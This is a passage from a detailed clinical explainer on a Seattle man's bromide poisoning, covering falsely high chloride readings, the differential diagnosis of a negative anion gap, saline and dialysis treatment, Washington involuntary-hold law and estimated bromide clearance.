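His chloride was therefore 84 minus the true gap. If the true gap was between 4 and 12, his chloride was between 72 and 80 mmol/L. The electrode's reading was 46 to 54 mmol/L too high, and dividing that excess by his 21 mmol/L of bromide gives a *k* of about 2.2 to 2.6.

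The laboratory reported too much chloride, although the man's blood probably contained far too little. Bromide made up a little over a fifth of the combined chloride and bromide in his blood.

This is an estimate, because the body of the case report gives no chloride result from a second method. The assumed gap starts at 4, below the usual range, because the man probably had fewer of the negative ions that the gap calculation leaves out than a healthy person. His phosphate was less than 1 mg/dL (the normal minimum is 2.5), and his albumin may also have been low after such a restrictive diet. According to Laakman and colleagues, each fall of 1 g/dL in albumin lowers the gap by about 2.5 mEq/L. If his true gap was 16, the top of their normal range, his chloride was 68 and *k* was 2.8.

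The unknown timing of the bromide test matters more. For example, if the sample was taken late and his bromide was 30 mmol/L when he arrived, his actual chloride at arrival was only 63 to 71 mmol/L and *k* was 1.8 to 2.1.

### How the estimate compares with other patients

The best check comes from a patient whose true chloride was measured separately. *Pseudohyperchloremia caused by the long-term use of phenobarbital and sodium bromide compound tablets* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 34-year-old woman with epilepsy who had taken 300 mg of sodium bromide a day for six months. Her chloride reading from an electrode was 130 mmol/L. Ion chromatography, which separates the ions before measuring each one, gave 112 mmol/L of chloride and 4.89 mmol/L of bromide. Each bromide ion had therefore raised the electrode's reading by as much as about 3.7 chloride ions would.

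The method used for the man predicts a chloride of 102 to 110 mmol/L for this woman, which is 2 to 10 mmol/L too low, because her true gap was only about 2, just outside the assumed range. If the man's gap was also 2, his chloride was 82 and *k* was 2.1, so an error of this kind would not change his estimates much.

The 82-year-old in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* is a less exact comparison. His chloride was 135 mmol/L by electrode and 103 by a colorimetric method, which measures a colour change in a chemical reaction. His bromide measured 1,100 mg/L in one test and 1,600 in another, or about 14 and 20 mmol/L. If the colorimetric method did not respond to bromide, *k* was between 1.6 and 2.3. But the method can respond to bromide, and if it registered each bromide ion as one chloride ion, *k* was between 2.6 and 3.3. The estimate for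 the man in Seattle falls within this wide range.

In the 82-year-old's urine, the electrode measured 61 mmol/L of chloride and colorimetry measured 45. The electrode result was 36 per cent higher than the colorimetry result in urine and 31 per cent higher in blood. The similarity makes sense if his kidneys were excreting bromide and chloride in roughly the proportions found in his blood.

His earlier chloride results, which ranged from 163 to more than 175 mmol/L, are harder to explain. His gap on arrival was −65. If he had the same amount of bromide then, *k* would have been between about 4.5 and 6.6. He may have had more bromide at the time, or the laboratory may have used a different machine for those tests, but the case report does not include this information.

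Vasuvattakul, Lertpattanasuwan and colleagues (1995) describe a patient with hallucinations who had been taking a sedative containing potassium bromide. The electrode gave a chloride reading of 176, and the anion gap was −60. The patient's bromide level was 44 mmol/L, twice the Seattle man's, but the calculated *k* is 2.5 to 2.6, very close to his.

A child's results fit much less well. *Spurious Hyperchloremia and Negative Anion Gap in a Child with Refractory Epilepsy* (Chegondi and Totapally, 2016) describes a 12-year-old girl who had taken potassium bromide for two years. Her chloride was 171 and her gap was −52, yet her bromide was only 691 mg/L (8.6 mmol/L), within the target range for treating epilepsy. The same calculation gives a *k* of about 7.5 to 8.4. Her bromide and chloride samples may have been taken at different times, but using the second day's gap of −43 still gives a *k*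 above 6. Either her hospital's electrode was unusually sensitive to bromide or the bromide result was too low.

*Acute Bromide Intoxication in a Patient with Preserved Renal Function* (Munekawa, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2020) describes a 70-year-old woman treated in Japan who had been taking painkillers containing bromvalerylurea, a sedative that releases bromide in the body. A blood gas machine reported a chloride of 137, while the main laboratory reported 94. Her bromide was 936 mg/L, or 11.7 mmol/L. The table gives *k* for all these patients. Where nobody measured chloride by a second method, *k* is based on an assumed true gap of 4 to 12.

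| Patient | Bromide (mmol/L) | Chloride by electrode (mmol/L) | Chloride ions counted per bromide ion (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man in Seattle | 21 | 126 | 2.2–2.6 |
| Vasuvattakul and colleagues' patient | 44 | 176 | 2.5–2.6 |
| The 82-year-old, compared with colorimetry | 14–20 | 135 | 1.6–3.3 |
| The 82-year-old, on arrival | 14–20 | 163–175 | 4.5–6.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues' patient | 4.9 | 130 | 3.7 |
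| Munekawa and colleagues' patient | 11.7 | 137 | 3.7–4.7 |
| Chegondi and Totapally's patient | 8.6 | 171 | 7.5–8.4 |

The man's figure is at the low end but not unusual. The comparison cannot confirm it exactly because *k* varies so much between patients. Much of that variation probably comes from the machines.

### Why the error depends on the machine

Jiang and colleagues tested their patient on several machines. One electrode-based machine reported a chloride of 130, but a blood gas analyser, which also used an electrode, reported 107. A third electrode-based machine gave only an interference warning. The manufacturers' figures for interference also differ. On the machine that reported 130, each mmol of bromide may add 5 mmol to the chloride reading. On the machine that gave the warning, 5 mmol/L of lithium bromide raised a reading from 83.0 to 91.5, or 1.7 mmol for each mmol of bromide.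 The blood gas analyser's manual lists bromide interference only from 10 mmol/L upwards, which is twice the patient's level.

The type of membrane alone does not predict the error. Farré and colleagues added bromide to a solution with a fixed amount of chloride and found only slight interference at low concentrations, although their electrode used a quaternary ammonium salt, as many others do. Jiang and colleagues suggest that differences in the membranes and in how companies make the reagents partly explain why the error varies. Other electrodes use silver and silver chloride, and bromide can react with their surface to form silver bromide.

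This makes a common rule of thumb unreliable. The rule is that 5 mEq/L of bromide adds about 20 mEq/L to the chloride reading, a *k* of 4. Chegondi and Totapally repeat it, as do Watanabe, Shiga and colleagues (2025) in *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea*. For the man, it would give a true chloride of 42 and a true gap of 42, which is hardly credible. It also fails for the 12-year-old, whose true chloride would be about 136 and whose gap would still be strongly negative. A laboratory could, however, work out a rule for its own machine, because Woody and colleagues found that the false chloride results and the gaps calculated from them correlated well with patients' bromide levels.

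Other methods make smaller errors. According to *Mind the Gap* (2015), electrodes are the most sensitive to bromide and coulometry is the least. A coulometer releases silver ions with an electric current until they have bound all the chloride, then calculates the amount of chloride from the charge used. To avoid interference, Lelièvre and Deguigne (2024) recommend coulometry in *Intoxications au brome enregistrées par le centre antipoison d'Angers entre 2000 et 2022* ("Bromine poisonings recorded by the Angers poison centre between 2000 and 2022").

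However, coulometry alone could be worse than an electrode for detecting bromism. Silver also binds bromide, one ion for one ion, so a coulometer should report roughly the total of chloride and bromide. The man's result would have been 93 to 101 mmol/L, close to normal, and his anion gap would have been between 4 and 12, so his doctors would have lost their best clue. Using both methods is more informative because a large difference between their results suggests that something other than chloride in the blood is affecting them.

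### Bromism with a normal chloride or gap

Even when a laboratory measures chloride with an electrode, a patient with a toxic bromide level can have a positive gap. For example, a patient might have a sodium of 140, a bicarbonate of 25, a true gap of 12 and 600 mg/L of bromide (7.5 mmol/L), which is above the lowest of the toxic thresholds. With a *k* of 2.4, the laboratory would report a chloride of about 114 and a gap of 1 or 2, which a doctor might notice was low.

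Another illness can also hide the bromide. Munekawa and colleagues' patient had eaten very little, and her blood contained large amounts of ketones, acids the body makes from fat when it is short of sugar. Ketones raise the gap because they are negative ions that the formula leaves out. With the main laboratory's chloride of 94, her gap would have been about +25, which suggests ketones or another acid and gives no sign of bromide. Her doctors noticed the problem because the blood gas machine happened to report a chloride of 137.

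The test may also give no chloride reading. The 19-year-old whom Watanabe and colleagues treated had readings above their electrode's limit of 150 mmol/L until the fourth day. Tada (2015), in *市販鎮痛薬の長期服用により偽性高クロール血症を認めた１例* ("A case of pseudohyperchloremia due to long-term use of over-the-counter painkillers"), describes a patient whose chloride the main laboratory could not measure on admission. Blood gas results showed a chloride of only 114 and an anion gap of 5.8, neither very alarming.

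It is hard to say how often chloride looks normal in bromism. Lelièvre and Deguigne found falsely high chloride in eight of ten measurements among patients reported to the Angers poison centre. The other two may not be cases where the test missed bromism, because some of the centre's patients had very little bromide in their blood, as little as 6.8 mg/L. Watanabe and colleagues list two earlier patients who had taken bromvalerylurea for years and had chloride levels of 106 and 107, but don't report the patients' bromide levels or how chloride was measured.

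Doctors can also miss bromism for a long time. *Bromide poisoning and false hyperchloraemia* (Hardy et al., 2000) describes a 36-year-old woman who was hospitalized three times with neurological and psychiatric symptoms. Her doctors did not find the cause during the first two stays. During the third, a falsely high chloride reading led them to bromide.

To rule out bromism, a laboratory has to measure bromide itself. A laboratory tested the man's sample with inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry, which breaks a sample into charged atoms and sorts them by mass. Bromine is much heavier than chlorine, so the two show up separately.

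## How the doctors narrowed the cause to bromide

The man's doctors suspected bromide before they had a bromide test result and before he told them what he had eaten. They started from his negative anion gap and ruled out other causes.

### From a new psychosis to a false chloride reading

When someone with no psychiatric history first becomes psychotic at 60, doctors look for a drug or a physical illness as the cause. The man's urine drug screen and blood alcohol level were normal. But hospital urine screens test for only a short list of drugs, such as amphetamines, cocaine and opioids, and do not detect bromide. A normal alcohol level rules out drunkenness but not alcohol withdrawal.

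The negative gap was a much better clue than the man's confusion and paranoia because it is far rarer. In the University of Iowa data, Laakman and colleagues found a negative gap in only 4 of 347,554 sets of emergency department results, or about one in 87,000.

*An Unexpected Gap* (2015), a summary of a teaching case on the blog of the kidney journal AJKD, divides the possible causes into four groups: a random laboratory error, too few of the negative ions that the formula omits, too many of the positive ions it omits, or something in the blood that consistently distorts one of the three measurements.

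Repeating the test exposes a random error, but not one that recurs every time. The 82-year-old in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* had six more chloride tests after the first two, and all gave results of 167 mmol/L or higher. His laboratory found no fault in its calibration, and no other patient in the hospital had an abnormally high chloride at the time. The error became clear only when the laboratory measured his chloride by a second method.

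The Seattle doctors noticed that the man's sodium reading was normal. A falsely low sodium reading can also make the anion gap negative, but with his chloride and bicarbonate readings, his true sodium would have had to be about 172 mmol/L to give a gap of 10. That level is life-threatening, and his vital signs and neurological examination were normal. The blood gas test had also confirmed his bicarbonate. The chloride reading was therefore the most likely to be wrong, so the doctors looked for a substance that the electrode could register as chloride.

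### The candidate causes

*Evaluating a low anion gap* (Haber, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2023) and *Serum Anion Gap* (Kraut and Madias, 2007) explain how various conditions lower the gap. The table compares the main possible causes with the findings in the body of the case report.

| Candidate | How it lowers the gap | What the case report records |
|---|---|---|
| Random laboratory error | One of the three measurements is wrong by chance | No specific repeat test, but weeks of monitoring |
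| Low albumin | Chloride replaces the protein's missing negative charge | Not mentioned |
| Abnormal antibodies | Positively charged proteins are balanced by extra chloride | Not mentioned |
| Lithium | Positive lithium ions are balanced by extra chloride | Not mentioned |
| High blood fats | Sodium reads too low or, with some methods, chloride reads too high | Normal fasting lipids |
| Salicylate | Some electrodes register it as chloride | Normal level |
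| Iodide | The electrode registers it as chloride | Not mentioned |
| Bromide | The electrode registers it as chloride | 1,700 mg/L |

Random error is the most common cause of a low anion gap, so Haber and colleagues advise doctors to repeat the test first. The case report does not describe this step, but it records that the man's chloride and anion gap returned to normal gradually over three weeks, so the abnormality must have appeared in more than one sample.

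Low albumin could not have explained his result, because even a complete lack of it would lower the anion gap by only about 10 mEq/L.

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, explains the man's negative anion gap even less well. Moving the gap from 10 to −21 would have taken about 31 mEq/L of extra positive charge. According to Kraut and Madias, patients on normal treatment have 0.5 to 1 mEq/L of lithium in their blood, and a substantial fall in the gap is more common above about 4 mEq/L. The man had reported taking no medicines, but these figures are stronger evidence against lithium than his report, because he had not mentioned the sodium bromide.

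Abnormal antibodies were a more serious possibility. Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the cells that make antibodies, can fill the blood with positively charged proteins. *Altered mental status and low anion gap in a patient with sickle cell anemia* describes a patient whose low gap led doctors to myeloma. But a gap as low as −21 would be very unusual in myeloma, which Kraut and Madias call a rare cause of any negative gap.

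They also report that such proteins can distort the sodium result. In severe macroglobulinemia, a related disease, some machines give sodium readings as much as 23 mEq/L too low. An error that large would mean the man's true sodium was 164 and his gap was +2, but a sodium that high is again hard to reconcile with his normal examination. If his bromide had come back normal, a test for abnormal antibodies would have been a sensible next step.

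These calculations don't rule out iodide, a rare cause of the same false chloride readings that bromide produces. The doctors could tell the two apart only by measuring them or finding out what the man had taken.

A lung problem was another possibility. People who breathe out too little carbon dioxide over a long period build up bicarbonate to compensate for the acid it forms. Laakman and colleagues found this pattern in 47 of their 133 samples with a negative gap, making it the second most common explanation after errors and contaminated samples. The man also had high carbon dioxide and high bicarbonate, so his breathing may explain the bicarbonate. But it doesn't explain his high chloride reading. The kidneys normally excrete more chloride when they retain bicarbonate, so his chloride should have been low. Only six of the 133 samples had high chloride, high bicarbonate and a sodium that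 was not low, as his did.

### Salicylate, blood fats and the poison centre's advice

Salicylate, which the body makes from aspirin, was the most urgent alternative to rule out. An overdose can cause confusion and can be fatal. It usually raises the anion gap by making the blood more acidic, but some electrodes misread salicylate as chloride, which can hide the increase or even make the gap negative. AJKD Blog adds that this error grows as an electrode ages, so the same laboratory could get different results from the same amount of salicylate.

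Salicylate did not fit well with the man's high carbon dioxide, because it stimulates breathing, which lowers carbon dioxide. The review *Acute Salicylate Toxicity* cites a study in which high salicylate levels raised one machine's chloride readings by 15 per cent. If the man's reading had been 15 per cent too high, his true chloride would have been about 110 mmol/L and his anion gap about −5, still well below normal. Other machines may make larger errors, so this calculation could not exclude salicylate, but his normal salicylate level did.

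The fasting lipid test was less informative. Very high blood fats can scatter light and make chloride look too high, but this affects laboratories that measure chloride by a colour change, and the Seattle hospital used an electrode. Fats can also lower sodium readings on machines that dilute the sample first. The test was an easy way to rule out high blood fats, but it mostly confirmed what the doctors could already infer from the man's normal sodium.

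The heavy metals the doctors were considering when they called Poison Control could explain some psychiatric symptoms but not the anion gap. Lead, for example, is toxic at a few thousandths of a millimole per litre, and that amount carries far too little charge to affect a calculation in whole millimoles.

Once the doctors had ruled out salicylate and blood fats, bromism was the most likely remaining cause. They credit this conclusion to their discussion with Poison Control and to UpToDate, an online reference for clinicians, but do not say who first suggested bromide. Toxicologists would have known the pattern well. *Historical QOD 12/19/08* (2008), a question of the day for specialists from the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology, gives a negative anion gap with high chloride as the laboratory sign of bromism. It treats a chloride level above 115 mEq/L as suggestive, and the man's was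 126 mEq/L.

Kraut and Madias rank bromide second only to laboratory error among the published causes of a negative gap. This ranking probably overstates how often bromide is the cause, because doctors are more likely to write up a case of bromism than a contaminated sample. The Iowa hospital found no bromism in 12 years. So before the doctors knew anything else about the man, a laboratory error was much more likely than bromide. Bromide became the leading candidate because his abnormal results persisted and his sodium and salicylate levels were normal.

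### Measuring the bromide

The doctors confirmed their suspicion with inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry, which sorts charged atoms by mass. The machine turns the diluted sample into a fine mist and charges its atoms by passing it through argon gas heated to several thousand degrees. It then counts the bromine atoms, and the laboratory compares the count with counts from samples containing known amounts of bromine.

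The method counts bromine atoms, so it cannot distinguish free bromide ions from bromine in a larger molecule, such as a sedative. That distinction matters little for someone who had been eating sodium bromide.

His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, compared with a reference range of 0.9 to 7.3 mg/L. That is about 233 times the upper limit, which Live Science describes as roughly 230 times higher than the normal range. The multiple is so large partly because people normally have very little bromide in their blood. Published thresholds for toxicity are a better guide to how badly poisoned he was, and his level was about 1.8 to 3.4 times those thresholds.

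Lelievre and Deguigne (2025) used the same method in *Intoxications related to bromide use* for eight patients reported to a French poison centre between 2000 and 2022. The patients' bromide levels ranged from 90 to more than 2,120 mg/L when they reached hospital. The Seattle man's level was therefore high even for bromide poisoning, but not unprecedented.

Iodine can interfere with bromide measurements. The laboratory that tested the 82-year-old recommends waiting at least 96 hours before testing a patient who has received iodine-based contrast, a dye that makes tissues easier to see on a scan. His iodide was very high after such a scan, but a second test confirmed the bromide result. The body of the Seattle case report doesn't mention a scan with contrast or a repeat bromide test. Still, the Seattle man's bromide level of 1,700 mg/L agrees well with the size of his negative anion gap, which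 doctors calculated from separate measurements.

The doctors write that his bromide level was "ultimately" 1,700 mg/L, but they don't say when they received the result. Many hospitals send bromide samples to an outside laboratory, which can take days, so his diagnosis may have been probable but unconfirmed for much of his stay.

### Which came first, the suspicion or the man's account

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* names bromism as the most likely cause, then describes the man's hallucinations, treatment and improvement, and then reports what he told the doctors about the salt. It presents the symptoms he described at that point, including acne and unsteadiness, as "further suggesting bromism", so the doctors must already have suspected it.

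The tests the doctors chose also support this order of events. Salicylate and fasting lipid tests help explain an unusual anion gap. If the man had already said he was eating sodium bromide, his doctors would have had much less reason to check his blood fats.

Packer, the psychiatrist who wrote the December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, gives the opposite order but cites no separate information from the hospital. The commentary is unreliable on other details too. It lists "lowered chlorine levels" among the laboratory findings, although the laboratory reported high chloride and the low true level is an inference. It also claims that the man distilled his water because he feared contamination, a motive absent from the body of the case report. An earlier patient of Packer's, whose bromism came to light through his wife, may have influenced the retelling, but this is a guess.

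The headline of Dolan's August 2025 article also reverses the order, presenting the psychosis as a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT's advice. Live Science's 2026 article places the man's disclosure after his improvement, but it retells the same case report, so it is not independent confirmation.

The case report is the best evidence for the order of events, but it is a summary written afterwards and doesn't give the time of each test or conversation. Doctors normally take a fasting lipid sample after at least eight hours without food, so unless the man had already been fasting, they probably settled on bromism the next morning at the earliest, around the time his psychosis was getting worse. The bromide result could have arrived before or after he told them about the salt, so his account may have strengthened the diagnosis before the laboratory confirmed it. The doctors already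 suspected bromism before either.

### When doctors caught or missed the same clue

Doctors can diagnose bromism without any useful history, as they did with the 82-year-old. Nobody found the source of his bromide, and his ipratropium inhaler contained far too little to explain the poisoning.

More often, doctors trace the bromide to the patient's medicines or supplements. In 2022, doctors reported on a 23-year-old man who was confused, agitated and unsteady after taking many dietary supplements. He had a large negative anion gap and a bromide level of 1,200 mg/L. His case closely resembles the Seattle man's, except that his supplements were an obvious source for doctors to check.

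*Mind the Gap* describes an eight-month-old boy with an anion gap of −56 whose medication list already included the source of the bromide, 185 mg of sodium bromide twice a day for seizures. The source was also identified for all eight of Lelievre and Deguigne's patients. Seven had taken a prescribed bromide medicine and one had taken potassium bromide.

A common medicine can be an overlooked source of bromide. *Bromism* (2020) describes a 47-year-old woman who came to an emergency department after deliberately overdosing on a cough suppressant, as she had several times in the previous months. Her chloride was 125 mmol/L, almost the same as the Seattle man's, but her anion gap was +1, which is low enough to investigate but less striking than a negative gap. The doctors gave her fluids and supportive care, and an outside laboratory eventually found high bromide.

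Her doctors had known about the cough medicine from the start. Its active ingredient, dextromethorphan, came as a hydrobromide salt, so each overdose also contained bromide. She denied taking anything else, which may well have been true. The published summary does not include her chloride results from the earlier visits, so it is unclear whether doctors had missed the same clue before.

Packer's patient, an older man with diabetes, is a clearer example of a missed clue. He saw ghosts and alien invaders, and he assaulted an intern because he thought a portable X-ray machine was part of an invasion. His doctors looked for pneumonia and a urinary infection. They then assumed his blood sugar was low and gave him glucose, which pushed it dangerously high. His admission tests had shown high chloride, but the doctors attributed this to laboratory error.

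They recognized that the chloride reading was wrong but did not ask why. Packer noticed that the man kept belching and asked his wife about it. She took a bottle of Bromo-Seltzer from her purse and said that he drank six or seven bottles a day. This presumably happened before bromide was removed from the product in 1975, or not long after. The man's diabetes had damaged his kidneys, so he would have excreted the bromide more slowly than a healthy person.

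After finding an anion gap of −18.2, close to the Seattle man's, Munekawa and colleagues took a careful history from their 70-year-old patient and learned that she was taking painkillers that release bromide. A careful history would have helped Packer's patient too. An impossible result is a reason to repeat the test and, if it persists, to ask what the patient has been taking.

### Questions that could have shortened the search

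The Seattle staff asked about medicines and supplements, but the man may not have thought of sodium bromide as either, since he was using it in place of salt. He told them on admission that he avoided certain foods and distilled his own water, which gave them a chance to ask more specific questions.

The most useful question would probably have been "What do you use instead of salt?" Asking what a patient has substituted for the foods he avoids is more likely to reveal an unusual substance than asking what he avoids, which can produce a long list of foods. The staff could then have asked whether he had bought any powders, salts or supplements online, how much he used each day and for how long. A photograph of the label would have been even more useful, because "salt substitute" could mean ordinary potassium chloride.

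The doctors treating the woman who took cough medicine needed to ask which product she took and how often, then check which salt of the active ingredient it contained. Those treating Packer's patient needed to ask about remedies bought without a prescription, and his wife could answer when he could not. A relative or friend might also have been able to describe the Seattle man's diet or bring in the container, but the case report does not record whether anyone was available to ask.

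The Seattle doctors also suggest that clinicians consider where patients get their health information. Asking "Have you changed your diet because of something you read?" would cover a chatbot as well as a book or website. In this case, the answer might have led the doctors directly to the man's chloride experiment.

Better questions might have shortened the Seattle doctors' uncertainty by only a day or so, since they suspected bromism early. The man also feared that people were poisoning him, so he might have refused to answer or given a misleading reply. But if he had named sodium bromide on the first day, the doctors could have treated it as the most likely cause without first working through the other causes of a negative anion gap.

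## Treatment, involuntary hold and recovery

The man's treatment began before anyone knew he had bromism. His first blood tests showed a phosphate level below 1 mg/dL, less than half the normal minimum. Muscles need phosphate for energy, and a level that low can weaken breathing and disturb the heartbeat, so it made sense to put him in a bed with a heart monitor. There his doctors gave him intravenous fluids and the electrolytes he lacked.

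The doctors blamed the low phosphate on refeeding syndrome. When a starved person starts eating again, the cells take phosphate out of the blood to process the food. The man described an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet, and tests showed he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. But refeeding syndrome normally appears after someone starts eating more, and his phosphate was already low when he arrived.

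### How salt water removes bromide

The body of *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* does not name the fluid he received or give its volume. But the doctors recommend "aggressive saline diuresis with intravenous normal saline" for bromism, so he probably received that. Normal saline would have replaced the table salt he had cut out of his diet, since each litre contains 9 g of it, which supplies 154 mmol each of sodium and chloride.

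Saline works because chloride and bromide compete to be reabsorbed in the kidneys. A patient given a lot of salt has to excrete a lot of it, and bromide leaves in the urine along with the chloride. Plain water would be much less effective because it supplies no chloride.

By a rough calculation, cutting bromide's half-life in this man from 12 days to 3 would take a little over four litres of saline a day. This assumes that he weighed 70 kg and that the kidneys excrete chloride and bromide in the proportions found in the blood, as the 82-year-old's urine results suggest. The man had about 97 mmol/L of the two ions combined, so a half-life of 12 days would mean excreting about 160 mmol of them a day, roughly the chloride in 9 g of table salt, an ordinary day's intake. A half-life of 3 days would mean excreting four times as much, which the saline would have to replace. With 2.5 litres a day,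 the half-life would be about five days. Extra sodium had an effect of similar size in Pavelka and colleagues' rats.

The false chloride reading of 126 mmol/L could have led a doctor to avoid saline, which contains more chloride than blood does. That would have been a serious mistake, because the man's true chloride was probably between 72 and 80 mmol/L and he needed more. As treatment worked, the measured chloride fell while his actual chloride rose.

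Saline probably also helped with his high bicarbonate (alkalosis). Kidneys short of chloride hold on to bicarbonate, and they can excrete the surplus once chloride is available again. His doctors thought the high bicarbonate came partly from chloride depletion and partly from his body's response to excess carbon dioxide, which they could not explain. The alkalosis resolved during his stay.

### Diuretics and dialysis

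Loop diuretics, such as furosemide, make the kidneys excrete more chloride and bromide by blocking a transporter in the loop of Henle, the part of the kidney's tubules that normally reabsorbs about a quarter of the filtered salt. The drugs also help patients excrete the large volume of fluid, which could otherwise collect in the lungs, especially if the heart is weak.

Giving a diuretic without enough saline could slow the removal of bromide, because the drug would flush out chloride as well as bromide, and kidneys short of chloride retain bromide. This would have been a particular risk for the Seattle man, who was already depleted. The body of the case report mentions no diuretic.

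Published half-lives for treated patients are less reliable than the 12-day figure, which comes from an experiment with healthy volunteers. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* gives less than three days for saline with a loop diuretic, citing a 1966 paper whose title names ethacrynic acid (a loop diuretic) and mannitol (a sugar alcohol that draws extra water into the urine). *Mind the Gap* gives about three days for hydration and sodium chloride, without mentioning a diuretic. The two papers attribute similar half-lives to different treatments. By the calculation above, saline alone can achieve three days, but only at a volume that many patients could not safely take.

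Dialysis is much faster. A machine pumps the patient's blood past a thin membrane, and bromide diffuses through it into a chloride-rich, bromide-free fluid on the other side. *Mind the Gap* reserves dialysis for severe poisoning or for patients whose kidneys work poorly. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity* says it shortens the process to "a few hours", citing a case report from 2009. One case is weak evidence for an exact figure, but the physics supports it. For a 70 kg man, a half-life of three hours would require the machine to clear bromide from about 110 mL of fluid a minute, which is realistic for such a small ion.

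At that rate, a four-hour dialysis session would lower a bromide level of 1,700 mg/L to about 675. The same drop would take four days with saline, given a three-day half-life, and 16 days without treatment. The level can rise a little after dialysis as bromide moves from the tissues back into the blood.

The Seattle man had little need for dialysis. His creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was normal at 0.97 mg/dL, and he was awake and able to talk.

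Other patients' outcomes are encouraging but hard to compare. The 23-year-old who had taken many dietary supplements slowly returned to normal over ten days on a maintenance saline drip. If bromide's half-life in his body was about five days, his level would have fallen from 1,200 to 300 mg/L in that time. The eight-month-old boy in *Mind the Gap* also received saline, then went home on the same dose of sodium bromide because other drugs had not controlled his seizures. The 82-year-old's family refused both saline diuresis and dialysis, and he died at home six weeks after leaving hospital. He had a history of cancer, scarred lungs and a muscle disease, so his death is weak evidence of what untreated bromism does.

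### The attempted escape and the legal hold

The Seattle man needed to stay in the hospital for saline treatment, but he tried to escape on the first day and was then placed on an involuntary psychiatric hold. The case report gives "grave disability" as the reason for the hold but does not describe the legal steps. If the hospital was in Seattle, as seems likely, Washington's Involuntary Treatment Act applied.

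Under Washington State law (*RCW 71.05.020 Definitions*, as certified in September 2023), a person is gravely disabled if a behavioral health disorder puts him in danger of serious physical harm because he fails to provide for his essential health or safety needs. He is also gravely disabled if the disorder causes him to deteriorate severely, with repeated and escalating loss of control over his thinking or actions, and he is not getting the care he needs.

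The first description fits the man well. He was very thirsty but afraid of the water he was offered, and he was trying to leave while his blood chemistry was dangerous. The second might fit too, since his paranoia was growing and he had begun to hallucinate.

The statute defines a mental disorder as any "organic, mental, or emotional impairment" that substantially harms a person's thinking or self-control. Psychosis caused by bromide is an organic impairment, so the probable poisoning was not a legal barrier to detaining him, and doctors did not have to settle the diagnosis first.

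Hospital doctors in Washington can start a hold, but a longer one needs authorization from a designated crisis responder, a mental health professional whom the county usually appoints. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.05.050 Voluntary application for treatment of a behavioral health disorder*, if a voluntary patient asks to leave, staff may keep them long enough to notify the responder, ordinarily until the next court day at the latest. If someone brought to an emergency room refuses admission, the limit is six hours from notification. The man had already been admitted, though to a medical bed, so it isn't obvious which rule his hospital would have followed.

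The responder investigates the facts and must find that grave disability puts the person in imminent danger. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.05.153 Emergency detention of persons with behavioral health disorders* allows 12 hours for this decision, but that period starts only once a clinician judges the patient medically stable enough for referral. The man had very low phosphate, so reaching that point might have taken some time.

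A first detention lasts at most 120 hours. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.05.180 Detention period for evaluation and treatment* (2023) excludes Saturdays, Sundays and holidays from the count, so someone detained on a Wednesday afternoon could be held until the following Wednesday afternoon. The limit was shorter until January 2021, according to the Washington State Hospital Association's *Change of Law*.

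Keeping him longer against his will would have required a court order. The Washington Supreme Court (2023) described involuntary detention, even for a person's own good, as "a profound deprivation of liberty" that requires due process. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.05.240 Petition for up to 14 days of involuntary treatment* requires a judge to hold a hearing before the first detention ends. The judge can order up to 14 more days if the person is more likely than not gravely disabled and no less restrictive alternative would be better for that person or others.

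Popular Science wrote that the hold lasted three weeks, the full length of the man's stay. This is legally possible, since a one-week hold plus 14 more days would add up to that, but it would have taken a court order, and the case report mentions none. He may equally well have agreed to stay once he improved.

A state regulation, the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 182-300-0100 Single bed certification*, allows officials to approve a single medical bed for a detained patient who is too ill for a psychiatric ward. Once the patient is medically stable and a suitable psychiatric bed is free, the hospital must transfer him, unless it agrees to continue the treatment and that is in his interest. The man moved from a medical bed to inpatient psychiatry in the same order, though his hospital may not have used this procedure.

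### What risperidone could and could not do

The doctors gave him risperidone and raised the dose to 3 mg a day, which would be a modest dose for schizophrenia. Risperidone blocks receptors for dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers. It can reduce hallucinations, delusions and agitation, sometimes even when their cause is physical.

Risperidone may relieve a frightened patient's distress and make him more likely to drink, keep a drip in his arm and stay in bed while his bromide level falls. It cannot treat the poisoning itself, because it does not bind bromide, help the kidneys excrete it or reverse its effect on nerve cells. Some of its side effects, including drowsiness, tremor and unsteadiness, resemble bromism, which is one reason to raise the dose gradually and stop the drug when the patient no longer needs it.

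It is impossible to tell how much of his improvement came from the antipsychotic and how much from the fluids. He was receiving both, and antipsychotics often take days or weeks to have their full effect, about as long as bromide takes to leave the body with treatment.

Even during an involuntary hold, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.05.215 Right to refuse antipsychotic medicine* requires staff to seek the patient's informed consent for antipsychotic medication. If he refuses, they can normally medicate him only if a second clinician agrees, no suitable treatment is less intrusive, and going without the drug risks serious harm, substantial deterioration or a much longer detention. In an emergency, staff can give the drug first, but someone has to review the decision within 24 hours. The case report does not record whether the man accepted risperidone.

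After fluids and electrolytes made him medically stable, he moved to the psychiatric ward. The need to track and restore his electrolytes explains only the first part of his three-week stay, though Live Science wrote in 2026 that doctors kept him the whole time for that reason.

### How much bromide was left after three weeks

The body of the case report gives only one bromide level, so it does not show how quickly the bromide left. The published half-lives allow an estimate:

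level after *t* days = 1,700 mg/L × 0.5^(*t* / half-life)

Three weeks is 1.75 bromide half-lives at the untreated rate and 7 at the fastest rate reported for saline. The table also includes a six-day half-life, roughly what a moderate amount of saline might produce.

| Days of treatment | 12-day half-life (mg/L) | 6-day half-life (mg/L) | 3-day half-life (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
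| 7 | 1,135 | 757 | 337 |
| 14 | 757 | 337 | 67 |
| 21 | 505 | 150 | 13 |

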